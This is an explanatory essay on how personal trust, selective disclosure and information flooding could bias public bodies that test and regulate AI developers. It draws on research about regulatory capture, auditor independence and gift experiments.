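# Personal Trust Between AI Developers and Their Regulators as a Capture Risk

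## What capture through personal trust means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence repeatedly steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Older accounts focus on money and jobs, but officials can also come to favour a firm because they know its people, admire them and depend on them for information. This is particularly relevant to artificial intelligence, because governments learn much of what they know about new models from the companies that build them.

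Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a 2010 visit to a major US financial institution by staff who were setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency to protect bank customers. An executive from another office mistook someone for one of the visitors and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they came from a bank regulator. The main regulator of a large US bank typically keeps some of its own staff on the premises, and Kwak attributes the remark to this arrangement, saying the official identified with the bank and saw the people from Washington as outsiders. Kwak names neither the agency nor a source, and the official may have been half joking. Still, nobody in the story offers or takes anything, and a bank customer who overheard the exchange might reasonably wonder how strictly that official would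 inspect the bank.

### The test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which includes Kwak's chapter, complain that commentators diagnose capture far too readily. Under their demanding test, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must cause the shift through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore first define the public interest specifically enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. The last and hardest step is to provide evidence that the industry meant to cause the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

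Showing that firms benefit from a rule is not enough to show capture. They can benefit because the regulator made a mistake, by coincidence, or because the rule serves everybody. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases. They think the American case that comes closest to passing is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove.

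A lawsuit that Kwak recounts shows how strict the test is. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank, arguing that its credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that late fees counted as "interest". Under federal law, that meant only South Dakota's rules applied to the fees, and Citibank had put its credit card business there because those rules suited it. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

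During a lawsuit, a regulator issued a rule that benefited a bank it supervised, but Kwak does not think anyone can confidently call this capture. Freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits might make credit cheaper, so it is debatable whether the rule served the public interest, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. Kwak finds the conduct of the Office of Thrift Supervision, another banking agency, harder to defend, because it let IndyMac Bancorp backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

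Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and they see it as a reason to repair an agency, not to abolish it. The distinction depends on harm to the public, not on motive. An agency could act wholly for the industry and still be only weakly captured, if the public was better off than it would be with no regulation.

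A weak regulator could be worse than none if it gives the public false comfort. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision is almost entirely nominal, and that with age it would lean more and more towards "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, often cited as evidence that the railways captured the commission, proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. It still describes the danger well, and the same danger applies to AI, because a public body that vouches for a model on thin evidence may discourage other people from checking it.

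### Money, information and culture

Materialist capture works through officials' self-interest. Besides bribes, Kwak lists better-paid jobs in the industry, agency budgets that depend on the regulated firms, and support for legislators who then pressure the agency.

In information capture, the industry influences a regulator through its control over what the regulator knows. Kwak takes the term from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who used it for flooding, in which complicated submissions can overwhelm an agency that must consider every submission. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds the opposite technique, in which firms share only selected parts of their evidence. A regulator that cannot check the selection or find evidence elsewhere ends up basing its decisions on the industry's data alone.

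Cultural capture influences what officials believe. In Kwak's account, it operates through unstated assumptions about the world that regulators and industry share, and it grows from shared identity, the industry's status and social ties. Relational capture is the part of cultural capture that comes from repeated personal contact and rapport. People usually mean this when they say a regulator has got too close to industry.

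Materialist and cultural capture often overlap in practice. The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, can lead to both. An official may go easy on a future employer, which is materialist capture. Officials who watch many colleagues make the move may also come to see the firm's representatives as people like themselves, later in their careers, which is cultural capture. The distinction still matters because the two kinds call for different remedies. A ban on gifts, for example, does not address the influence on an official who sincerely believes what a respected acquaintance at the company has told her.

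Her sincerity makes the strict test harder to apply, though. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as every other kind, so the firms must have deliberately set out to shape officials' outlook for private benefit, even if the officials are unaware of it. But much of what Kwak describes can happen without a plan. He quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who in 2008 described officials taking on the outlook of the interests they regulate "as if by osmosis". Kwak concedes that cultural capture in his sense does not always meet the strict definition, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it decided an outcome, since there are always several explanations for why a person believes something.

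He replies that a government which ignored it on those grounds would protect its regulatory process from bribery but from no other influence. That seems right, but the standard for calling something capture stays the same. A study that finds officials going easy on people they know has found a bias, which the industry may or may not have cultivated. Calling that bias capture requires further evidence about the firms' conduct and about harm to the public.

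### Influence, and why regulators need it

Every careful definition of capture requires more than influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who apply the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. If companies persuade a government to adopt a policy that benefits the public, no capture has occurred, however hard they lobbied. This definition is broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not list intent as a condition.

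In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of them then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that US policy on such models reflected capture, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about the older fear that big firms would use strict rules to shut out rivals. Experts described information management as a channel of influence in nine interviews and the industry's status in seven. These findings are early expert opinions. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. A critic who alleges capture in this field will therefore face disagreement from the start about what the public interest is.

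Regulators also find it hard to do without companies' influence. Von Knebel writes that almost all the expertise regulators need is inside the firms they regulate. Public bodies struggle to match private salaries, and intellectual property rights keep them from seeing much of the relevant information. Regulators still have to write enforceable standards for systems that may not exist yet. An official who has never spoken to the engineers behind a model's safeguards may not know which questions to ask about them.

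Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable because it gives regulators a better view of the technology. Von Knebel concludes that regulators can't realistically avoid contact with industry, so they have to choose how to arrange it. He warns that an agency that borrows expertise without building its own may grow more dependent over time. The regular contact with developers that gives a regulator much of its competence would therefore also be the source of any bias from rapport.

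### Who oversees AI developers, and what they see

An oversight body is any public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI developers, whether or not it has legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, and relies on developers' goodwill for access, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards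 and Technology, grew out of the American AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. California passed a law in 2025 under which developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, provided for an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

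What these bodies learn about a model depends on whether they get a briefing, a demonstration or an independent evaluation. In a briefing, the developer's staff tell officials what they have found, in a meeting or a document, and the officials do not see the model at work. In a developer demonstration, officials are shown the model's abilities or safeguards, but the developer chooses the tasks, the setup or the results shown. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer decides the tasks, the setup and the reporting. If the question is whether a model will help with a cyberattack, officials at a briefing hear that it refuses, and at a demonstration they watch it refuse requests that the company picked. In an independent evaluation, they write their own requests, try their own ways round the safeguards and report what happened. An exercise is a demonstration if the developer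 makes even one of these choices, so officials who type their own questions into a system that the company has configured for the occasion are still at a demonstration. Public announcements seldom make clear which kind of exercise took place. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported in October that the AI Security Institute was conducting "rigorous evaluations" of the newest models, following work with developers and the US government, but readers could not tell from that who had set the terms. Officials take the most on trust in a briefing and much less in an independent evaluation, though even there the evaluators may have to take the company's word that the model they tested is the one the public will get.

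Two questions remain. The first is whether personal trust biases oversight. Trust alone is not bias, because an official who has checked a company's reports for years and found them accurate has good grounds for believing the next one. Oversight is biased when two officials with the same facts would reach different judgements because one knows and likes the people concerned. The second question is what prevents this bias and what is lost in preventing it, since a rule that kept officials away from developers would also cut them off from much of the available information.

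## How rapport and selected information could bias a regulator

### What self-interest leaves unexplained

The economist George Stigler gave the study of capture its modern form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists of the time assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. The state can coerce people, which no firm can do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. Consumers far outnumber producers, but each loses so little from any one rule that they have little reason to learn about it.

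Stigler's best illustration comes from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern about road damage can hardly explain that difference. Stigler also found that weight limits were looser in states with longer railway hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

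Stigler's theory is weaker at explaining why regulation begins. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2022 collection from Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman points out that industries have often opposed new regulation, including the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. Peltzman thinks Stigler's insight better explains what happens afterwards, when the industry can count on a hearing from the new agency.

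Stigler also says little about what individual officials believe. In his account, commissioners serve an industry because their political support and rewards depend on it. He thought it pointless to preach to them, and wanted to change that support and reward them on some other basis. But different rewards would not change the mind of an official who sincerely agrees with the firm. Kwak told ProMarket, an economics publication, that many US financial regulators before the 2008 crisis probably thought they were doing the right thing when they deregulated.

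### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak proposes three mechanisms, each relying on different psychology. One is identity, the tendency to accept a position more readily from someone who seems to belong to one's own group. Even when psychologists sort strangers into groups at random or by a trivial attribute, the strangers give more money to members of their own group, reward them more and punish them less. Outside the laboratory, a Swiss military training programme assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, and they trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted the other trainees.

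People also like to act as they think a member of their group should, so how an official sees her job affects which arguments persuade her. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument that unlimited late fees make credit cheaper than one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary customers, even though both want those customers to be better off. Before 2010, no US agency's main task was to protect bank customers, and few people became bank regulators to do that. Kwak contrasts this with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which attracts people who already want to protect the environment.

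The revolving door adds to this identification. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak infers identification from careers and mandates, though researchers can also measure it by surveying officials. The experiments he cites also differ considerably from a bank inspection, because the participants mostly had small sums at stake and had no professional duty to be impartial.

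Status can influence even an official who feels no kinship with the industry. In one experiment, participants believed that a trivia quiz had picked out some of them as "stars", although the selection was effectively random. In a later bargaining game, people offered the stars more money. In another experiment, low-status participants tended to copy high-status ones who gave to charity first, but high-status participants copied low-status ones less often. Kwak suggests that people may treat a high-status person's behaviour as a kind of instruction, or may imitate it in the hope of gaining status themselves.

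This influence matters most where people find it hard to learn for themselves. Bank regulators had this difficulty when they set capital requirements, the minimum funds a bank must hold against losses. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was statistical models that famous economists endorsed but some regulators probably could not follow. Deferring to the economists was reasonable, since expert endorsement is often a good sign that a theory is right. But the models were also prestigious, and an official could not easily tell how much of her confidence in them came from their prestige.

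Relationships matter because people care what others think of them, especially others they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work. This effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped. An official who will see the same company lawyer next month has a similar reason to avoid a quarrel. Kwak quotes the scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who thought regulators cooperate with firms partly because they want "a conflict-free work life".

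Goodwill can build quickly. In November 2009 the blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a briefing at the US Treasury, where, according to Kwak, the only material benefit was cookies. Waldman left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little."

Anyone who keeps turning up, including a consumer group, can in principle benefit from this pressure, but firms can better afford to do so. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, looked back at 475 meetings over the previous five months and thought that more than 90% had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

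Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where officials resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, and where the industry has high status and a purpose officials can admire. Technical complexity also makes capture easier, because officials who cannot judge a claim on its merits have to judge the person making it. And if laws and public scrutiny make bribes and favours harder to use, an industry has more reason to rely on softer methods. Kwak told ProMarket that technology probably meets the conditions, since people see it as the future and struggle to assess what its companies tell them. He added that technology firms often have powerful opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over net neutrality. It is less obvious who would oppose an AI developer when it discusses a safety test with a government institute.

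### Burying the regulator in information

Officials who resist all of this can still lose control of a decision. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when US agencies are flooded with information while writing rules. An agency has to consider every comment it receives, but nothing limits how long or technical the comments can be. Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the length of a brief and even its font size. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore keep sending the agency letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions.

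Each of these makes the process more expensive for everyone else to follow. Groups that speak for the public begin to drop out, partly because they cannot explain to their donors why an obscure technical dispute deserves the money. That leaves the agency with one well-informed side, which is also the most likely to sue. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Staff who joined because they believed in the agency's mission may be relieved to let industry write a rule, because it gets finished sooner.

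Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted contacts with the EPA about its limits on toxic air emissions from more than 100 industries. Before publishing each proposed rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal communications with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then submitted about 81% of the formal comments, compared with 4% from public interest groups, and the changes that followed favoured industry by four to one. This imbalance does not prove that the changes were bad, because companies know their own plants and some of their comments may have corrected mistakes.

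Flooding also makes rapport more valuable. Kwak notes that people who cannot resolve competing theories tend to fall back on signals such as status and familiarity. An official who has 2,000 pages to read and knows a friendly engineer at the company will probably call the engineer. A body that tests AI models by agreement and writes no rules has no legal duty to consider every submission, so that part of Wagner's argument does not apply to it. However, a very long technical report could still exhaust a small team.

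### What to infer from missing results

A firm can also influence a regulator by leaving things out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to report to a decision maker but cannot misstate them. If reporting costs nothing and the regulator can tell when something is missing, the regulator should assume that whatever the firm has withheld is very unfavourable. A firm that expects this reaction does best to disclose everything.

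Suppose, for example, that an AI model has a 50% chance of being safe. A safe model passes each independent test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6. The regulator knows that the developer has run ten tests. A developer whose model passed all ten will disclose this, because it raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe to 98%. The regulator can therefore infer that a silent developer's model failed at least one test. This gives a developer with nine passes a reason to disclose all ten results, which justify a belief of 91%. If it stayed silent, the regulator would group it with developers whose results were worse. The same reasoning then applies to a developer with eight passes, and so on down, until the regulator infers that any silent developer had the worst possible result.

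The argument fails if the regulator does not know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose the developer shows three passes. If it ran only those three tests, a safe model had a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 chance of passing them all, and an unsafe one had a 0.216 chance. The regulator's belief that the model is safe should then rise from 50% to 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.216), or 77%. But if the developer ran ten tests and picked three passes to show, that belief should stay near 50%, because even an unsafe model passes at least three tests out of ten about 99% of the time.

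A regulator who considers the two explanations equally likely should end up at 59%. She should also raise her estimate of the chance that the results were selected from 50% to about 68%, because a developer that picks which results to report can nearly always produce three passes, while one that runs only three tests often cannot.

The regulator's trust affects how likely she thinks each explanation is. Suppose she has worked with the developer's team for years and is 90% sure they would have mentioned any other tests. She will end up at 72%, while a colleague who has never met them and gives even odds will end up at 59%. Both calculate correctly, but unless her confidence rests on checks of the team's past reports, the extra 13 percentage points come from rapport. If she were certain that nothing was missing, she would infer nothing from the team's silence about other tests.

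Even 50% is a high estimate, because it assumes that every developer would show three passes whatever its other results were. Milgrom's sceptic, who knows there were ten tests, would infer from the seven withheld results that the model had failed those tests. A safe model would almost never fail seven tests out of ten, so she would put the probability that this one is safe far below 1%.

She can avoid the guesswork by drawing the three tests herself. An unsafe model will fail at least one of them 78% of the time. If the model passes all three, she can raise her belief that it is safe to 77% without assuming anything about the developer's candour. A safe model will also fail at least one 27% of the time, so a single failure is a reason to run more tests before deciding. Real safety tests often overlap, so passing a test much like the last one is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

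People seem to find it hard to be sceptical about withheld information even when no friendship is involved. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' expectations of how receivers would behave were accurate on average. An official who accepts partial results may get little such feedback, because she may not learn the other results for months, if ever.

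### When trust pays

Constant suspicion also has drawbacks. Ayres and Braithwaite made the best-known case for cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that regulators start with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence only if a firm keeps failing to comply. Once it complies, the regulator returns to persuasion. They argued that punishing firms that mean well makes them resentful and teaches them to resist, whereas persuasion uses fewer resources and leaves inspectors more time for the firms that need watching. Kwak also accepts that close relationships can help regulators and firms share useful information.

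In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz analysed cooperation between a firm and a regulatory agency as a repeated game. In each round, the firm either complies in good faith or evades the rules, and the agency enforces them either flexibly or strictly. If they meet only once, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly, although both would prefer good faith and flexibility. If they expect to keep meeting, the agency can offer flexibility for as long as the firm complies, and the firm may decide that a good relationship is worth more than what it would gain by cheating.

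Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the agency detecting evasion. Say the firm gains 3 points from a cooperative round, 5 from evading a flexible agency and 1 from a round of open conflict. If the agency catches the firm evading, it never trusts the firm again, and every later round is open conflict. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the firm can expect nine more rounds on average. Evading once gains it 2 extra points now, but if it gets caught, it loses 2 points in each of those nine rounds, or 18 in all. Evading therefore gains the firm nothing on average if the agency catches at least one evasion in nine, or about 11%.

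The agency therefore does not need to catch much, but it does need to keep looking, because cooperation works only while detection is likely enough to make honesty a firm's better option. An official who has come to trust a firm through cooperation sees less reason to check it, and if enough of her colleagues feel the same, detection may fall below that level.

Responsive regulation also assumes that the regulator can tell a willing firm from an evasive one and has penalties it is prepared to use. The UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' goodwill for access, can persuade them but has few stronger measures to use if persuasion fails. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that the repeated dealings and wide discretion that foster cooperation can foster capture too. Rotating officials, the usual remedy, interferes with both, so they favoured tripartism, which gives an outside public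 interest group full access to the regulatory process and the power to enforce the rules itself.

### The problem of proof

Kwak thinks cultural capture can rarely be proved in a given case. Psychologists can separate people's motives in a laboratory, but he doubts that anyone could do so for real regulatory policy. The same problem affects his main case, US financial policy. Academic finance, conservative think tanks and presidents who appointed deregulators all pushed policy in the same direction, and he claims only that cultural capture probably helped.

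Patterns across many decisions are easier to test. If an agency assigns inspectors to firms more or less at random, researchers can compare the grades given by inspectors who know a firm well with those given by newcomers. More lenient grades from the first group would not be enough to show bias, because an experienced inspector may know that an odd-looking practice is harmless. Researchers would also need a later outcome that the inspectors do not control, such as accidents or bank failures. If, among similar firms with the same grade, those graded by inspectors who knew them well go on to have more accidents, familiarity has probably made the inspectors too generous. If the accident rates are the same, the lenient inspectors may have known more about the firms.

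In a single case, the best evidence would probably be documents. They might show that a draft finding became milder after a meeting that produced no new facts, or that a company's internal plan named the officials it hoped to win over. Such a plan would also bear on the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. An oversight body could gather its own evidence by giving the same test results to a second team that has never met the developer and does not know whose model it is grading. If both teams record their judgements before anyone compares them, a consistent gap across many models would be hard to explain by the test results alone.

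## Experiments on gifts, social contact and who pays the auditor

Experimenters can solve part of the problem of proof by choosing at random who receives a gift or a dinner invitation, or who is paid by someone new. If the two groups' judgements then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments with auditors, legislators and students.

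### The Gujarat pollution audits

The most ambitious of these experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm. Most auditing works this way, including when an AI company hires its own auditor. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

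The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe working with the board to change this for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and they left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors'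 readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, while the colleges' figure was 56%.

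The colleges' readings did not bunch below the limit. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where plants could narrowly meet it, so neither possibility explains the bunching.

Under the new arrangement, the gap of 29 percentage points between the auditors and the colleges shrank to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, against 14% of the colleges'. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned the firm than when the plant had hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

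About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors than at the others. (For the usual measure of organic waste in water, 0.13 standard deviations is about 27 milligrams a litre, and the legal limit is 30.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limit hardly moved, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's pattern of punishment, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

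The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because it depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was borderline statistically significant. They believe the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

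It is harder to tell which change made the auditors honest. The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone checked the work, and later added a bonus for accuracy. They made all these changes at the same plants because the sample was too small to test each one separately. There are two clues, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately for plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked one of their clients. Both clues concern checks and bonuses, and nothing in the trial isolates the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

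Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally checks their readings. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their readings, they can pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. A government that copied only the random assignment therefore couldn't count on getting the same results as Gujarat.

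The trial is also much more about money than rapport. The auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, which left little time to get to know the staff. An audit firm that reports honestly for one client and falsely for another in the same season is presumably misreporting on purpose. A bonus for accuracy might do little to correct an official who sincerely believes a developer she has come to like.

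### Taking a side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this sincere kind of error. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors.

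The difference is modest, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the auditors had no real client to please. If anything, they had reason to be unusually careful, because they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had just come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, who negotiated the sale of a company. The buyer and the seller each had an adviser. The advisers first gave their views openly, then wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure. The private valuations averaged $17.6 million among sellers' advisers and $9.8 million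 among buyers' advisers.

Advisers who received a fixed fee had nothing to gain from favouring their client, but they still did so. The gap between the two sides was not significantly wider when advisers shared in the client's profit or hoped for more work. The advisers realised that their role had affected them but underestimated how much, attributing about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap to it.

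Money had a large effect in Gujarat but almost none in the laboratory experiment by Moore and colleagues. One likely reason is that the laboratory sums were tiny. Another is that the Gujarat researchers changed what auditors were willing to report, while Moore and colleagues measured what advisers believed. An auditor who knows the true figure can start reporting it as soon as it pays to do so, but the advisers had already come to believe their own figures.

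The third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, varied how much contact advisers had with their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. Private valuations again differed depending on which side the adviser worked for ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias. Advisers who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average and the rest by $3.5 million, but with only 56 advisers this difference could be chance.

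The most direct laboratory test of rapport between an adviser and a client found no clear effect. A few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for years of shared work, and with fewer than 20 advisers in each group, the test could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result suggests that working on someone's side can bias people at least as much as liking that person. Staff at an oversight body that helps a developer repair a safeguard and then grades the repair may be in much the same position as these advisers, even if they never socialize with the developer's engineers.

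### Gifts and dinners

Gifts can bias a decision even when the recipient has nothing more to gain. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) had students in Munich play a game in which one student chose between two products for another, the client. The chooser earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round and was told to act in the client's best interest. The products were simple lotteries, so the better one was easy to identify. In each round, one of the two sellers could give the chooser a gift worth two tokens.

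The seller had to decide on the gift before learning how good the product was, so the chooser could not infer quality from the gift. Players also changed partners anonymously after every round, and sellers never found out which product the chooser had picked, so a chooser who favoured the giver could expect nothing in return.

Choosers picked that seller's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, 68% of the time after a gift, and 21% of the time when the seller could have given the gift but kept it. In some rounds the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would want it, but after a gift choosers still bought it for their clients in almost half the cases. When students bought for themselves in another version of the game, fewer than 5% chose the bad product after a gift.

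Nearly all the choosers agreed that the seller wanted to influence them. On average, they estimated almost exactly how often they had picked what the client would have wanted (64%), though they thought other choosers had given in more often. The advisers in the valuation experiments, by contrast, could not tell how far their judgments had shifted. An official may therefore notice that a favour is influencing them and still act on it.

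Malmendier and Schmidt also tested some common remedies. Telling clients about the gift and the chooser's decision made little difference. Tripling the gift weakened its effect, from 68% to 50%, perhaps because choosers expected a seller to pass on such a valuable gift and felt less grateful. This result counts against rules that ban only large gifts. Letting clients share their profits with the chooser helped, but clients offered to do so only 30% of the time, and when they didn't, choosers favoured the giver even more. In the 2012 paper, Malmendier and Schmidt concluded that disclosure and size limits were not effective. In the published version (2017), they wrote more cautiously that these measures may be ineffective. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that in certain domains "we should indeed abolish" gifts.

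The Munich choosers were repaying a favour rather than pursuing their own interest, so the experiment is relevant to officials who would never take money. A public body that tests AI models by agreement receives access that the developer could have refused. If its staff experience this as a favour, they may feel they owe something in return, even if the agreement is published. Nobody has tested this, and access to a model differs from a gift of two tokens in that the staff need it to do their jobs.

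In the best-known field experiment on social contact, a lobbying firm randomly chose which members of a US state legislature to lobby in a social setting (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, *Social Lobbying*, 2022). Those legislators more often publicly supported the interest group's preferred policy. *Limits of Lobbying* (2022) adds that the lobbyists worked through legislators' staff, and that positions changed only when a lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, not when the lobbyist made the case in the capitol building.

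This is good evidence that the setting matters, because real lobbyists were pursuing a real policy. But unlike an office visit, a dinner gives the guest a meal and a relaxed evening, and the guest may well give the lobbyist more time. The experiment therefore cannot separate rapport from the gift effect that Malmendier and Schmidt found. It also needs an independent repeat, because one author worked at a lobbying company, K Street Consulting. Legislators take sides openly as part of their job, so publicly backing a bill after a pleasant dinner is a smaller step for them than changing a test result would be for a safety inspector.

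### Rotation in the laboratory

If repeated contact causes the trouble, one obvious remedy is to rotate officials to a different firm after a fixed time. The economist Klaus Abbink tested rotation in 2004 with a bribery game, in which one player could pay another to make a decision that benefited the briber and harmed everyone else in the experiment. According to Malmendier and Schmidt's summary, bribery could persist when the same two players kept dealing with each other, and staff rotation significantly reduced it. This makes sense because a briber can't enforce the deal in court and has to trust the official to deliver. The official has more reason to deliver if she expects another payment later.

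Rotation may be less effective against a feeling of obligation. In the Munich game, choosers met new sellers in every round, and gifts still influenced their choices. Gujarat's limit of three years per plant did not keep its auditors honest either. An auditor who moved on needed another client, and the next plant's owners also wanted a lenient report. This is less of a problem for public officials, because their agency pays them whichever firm they inspect.

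### Groups and status

Much of the laboratory evidence behind cultural capture comes from economic games about group identity and status. Besides the experiments on random groups and quiz "stars", Kwak cites work in which people dealt more honestly with members of their own group. Such effects grew when players were more aware of group membership. In one experiment, players acted more aggressively when their own group was watching and more deferentially when the other group was. Bank supervisors who work on a bank's premises are watched by the other group for most of the day.

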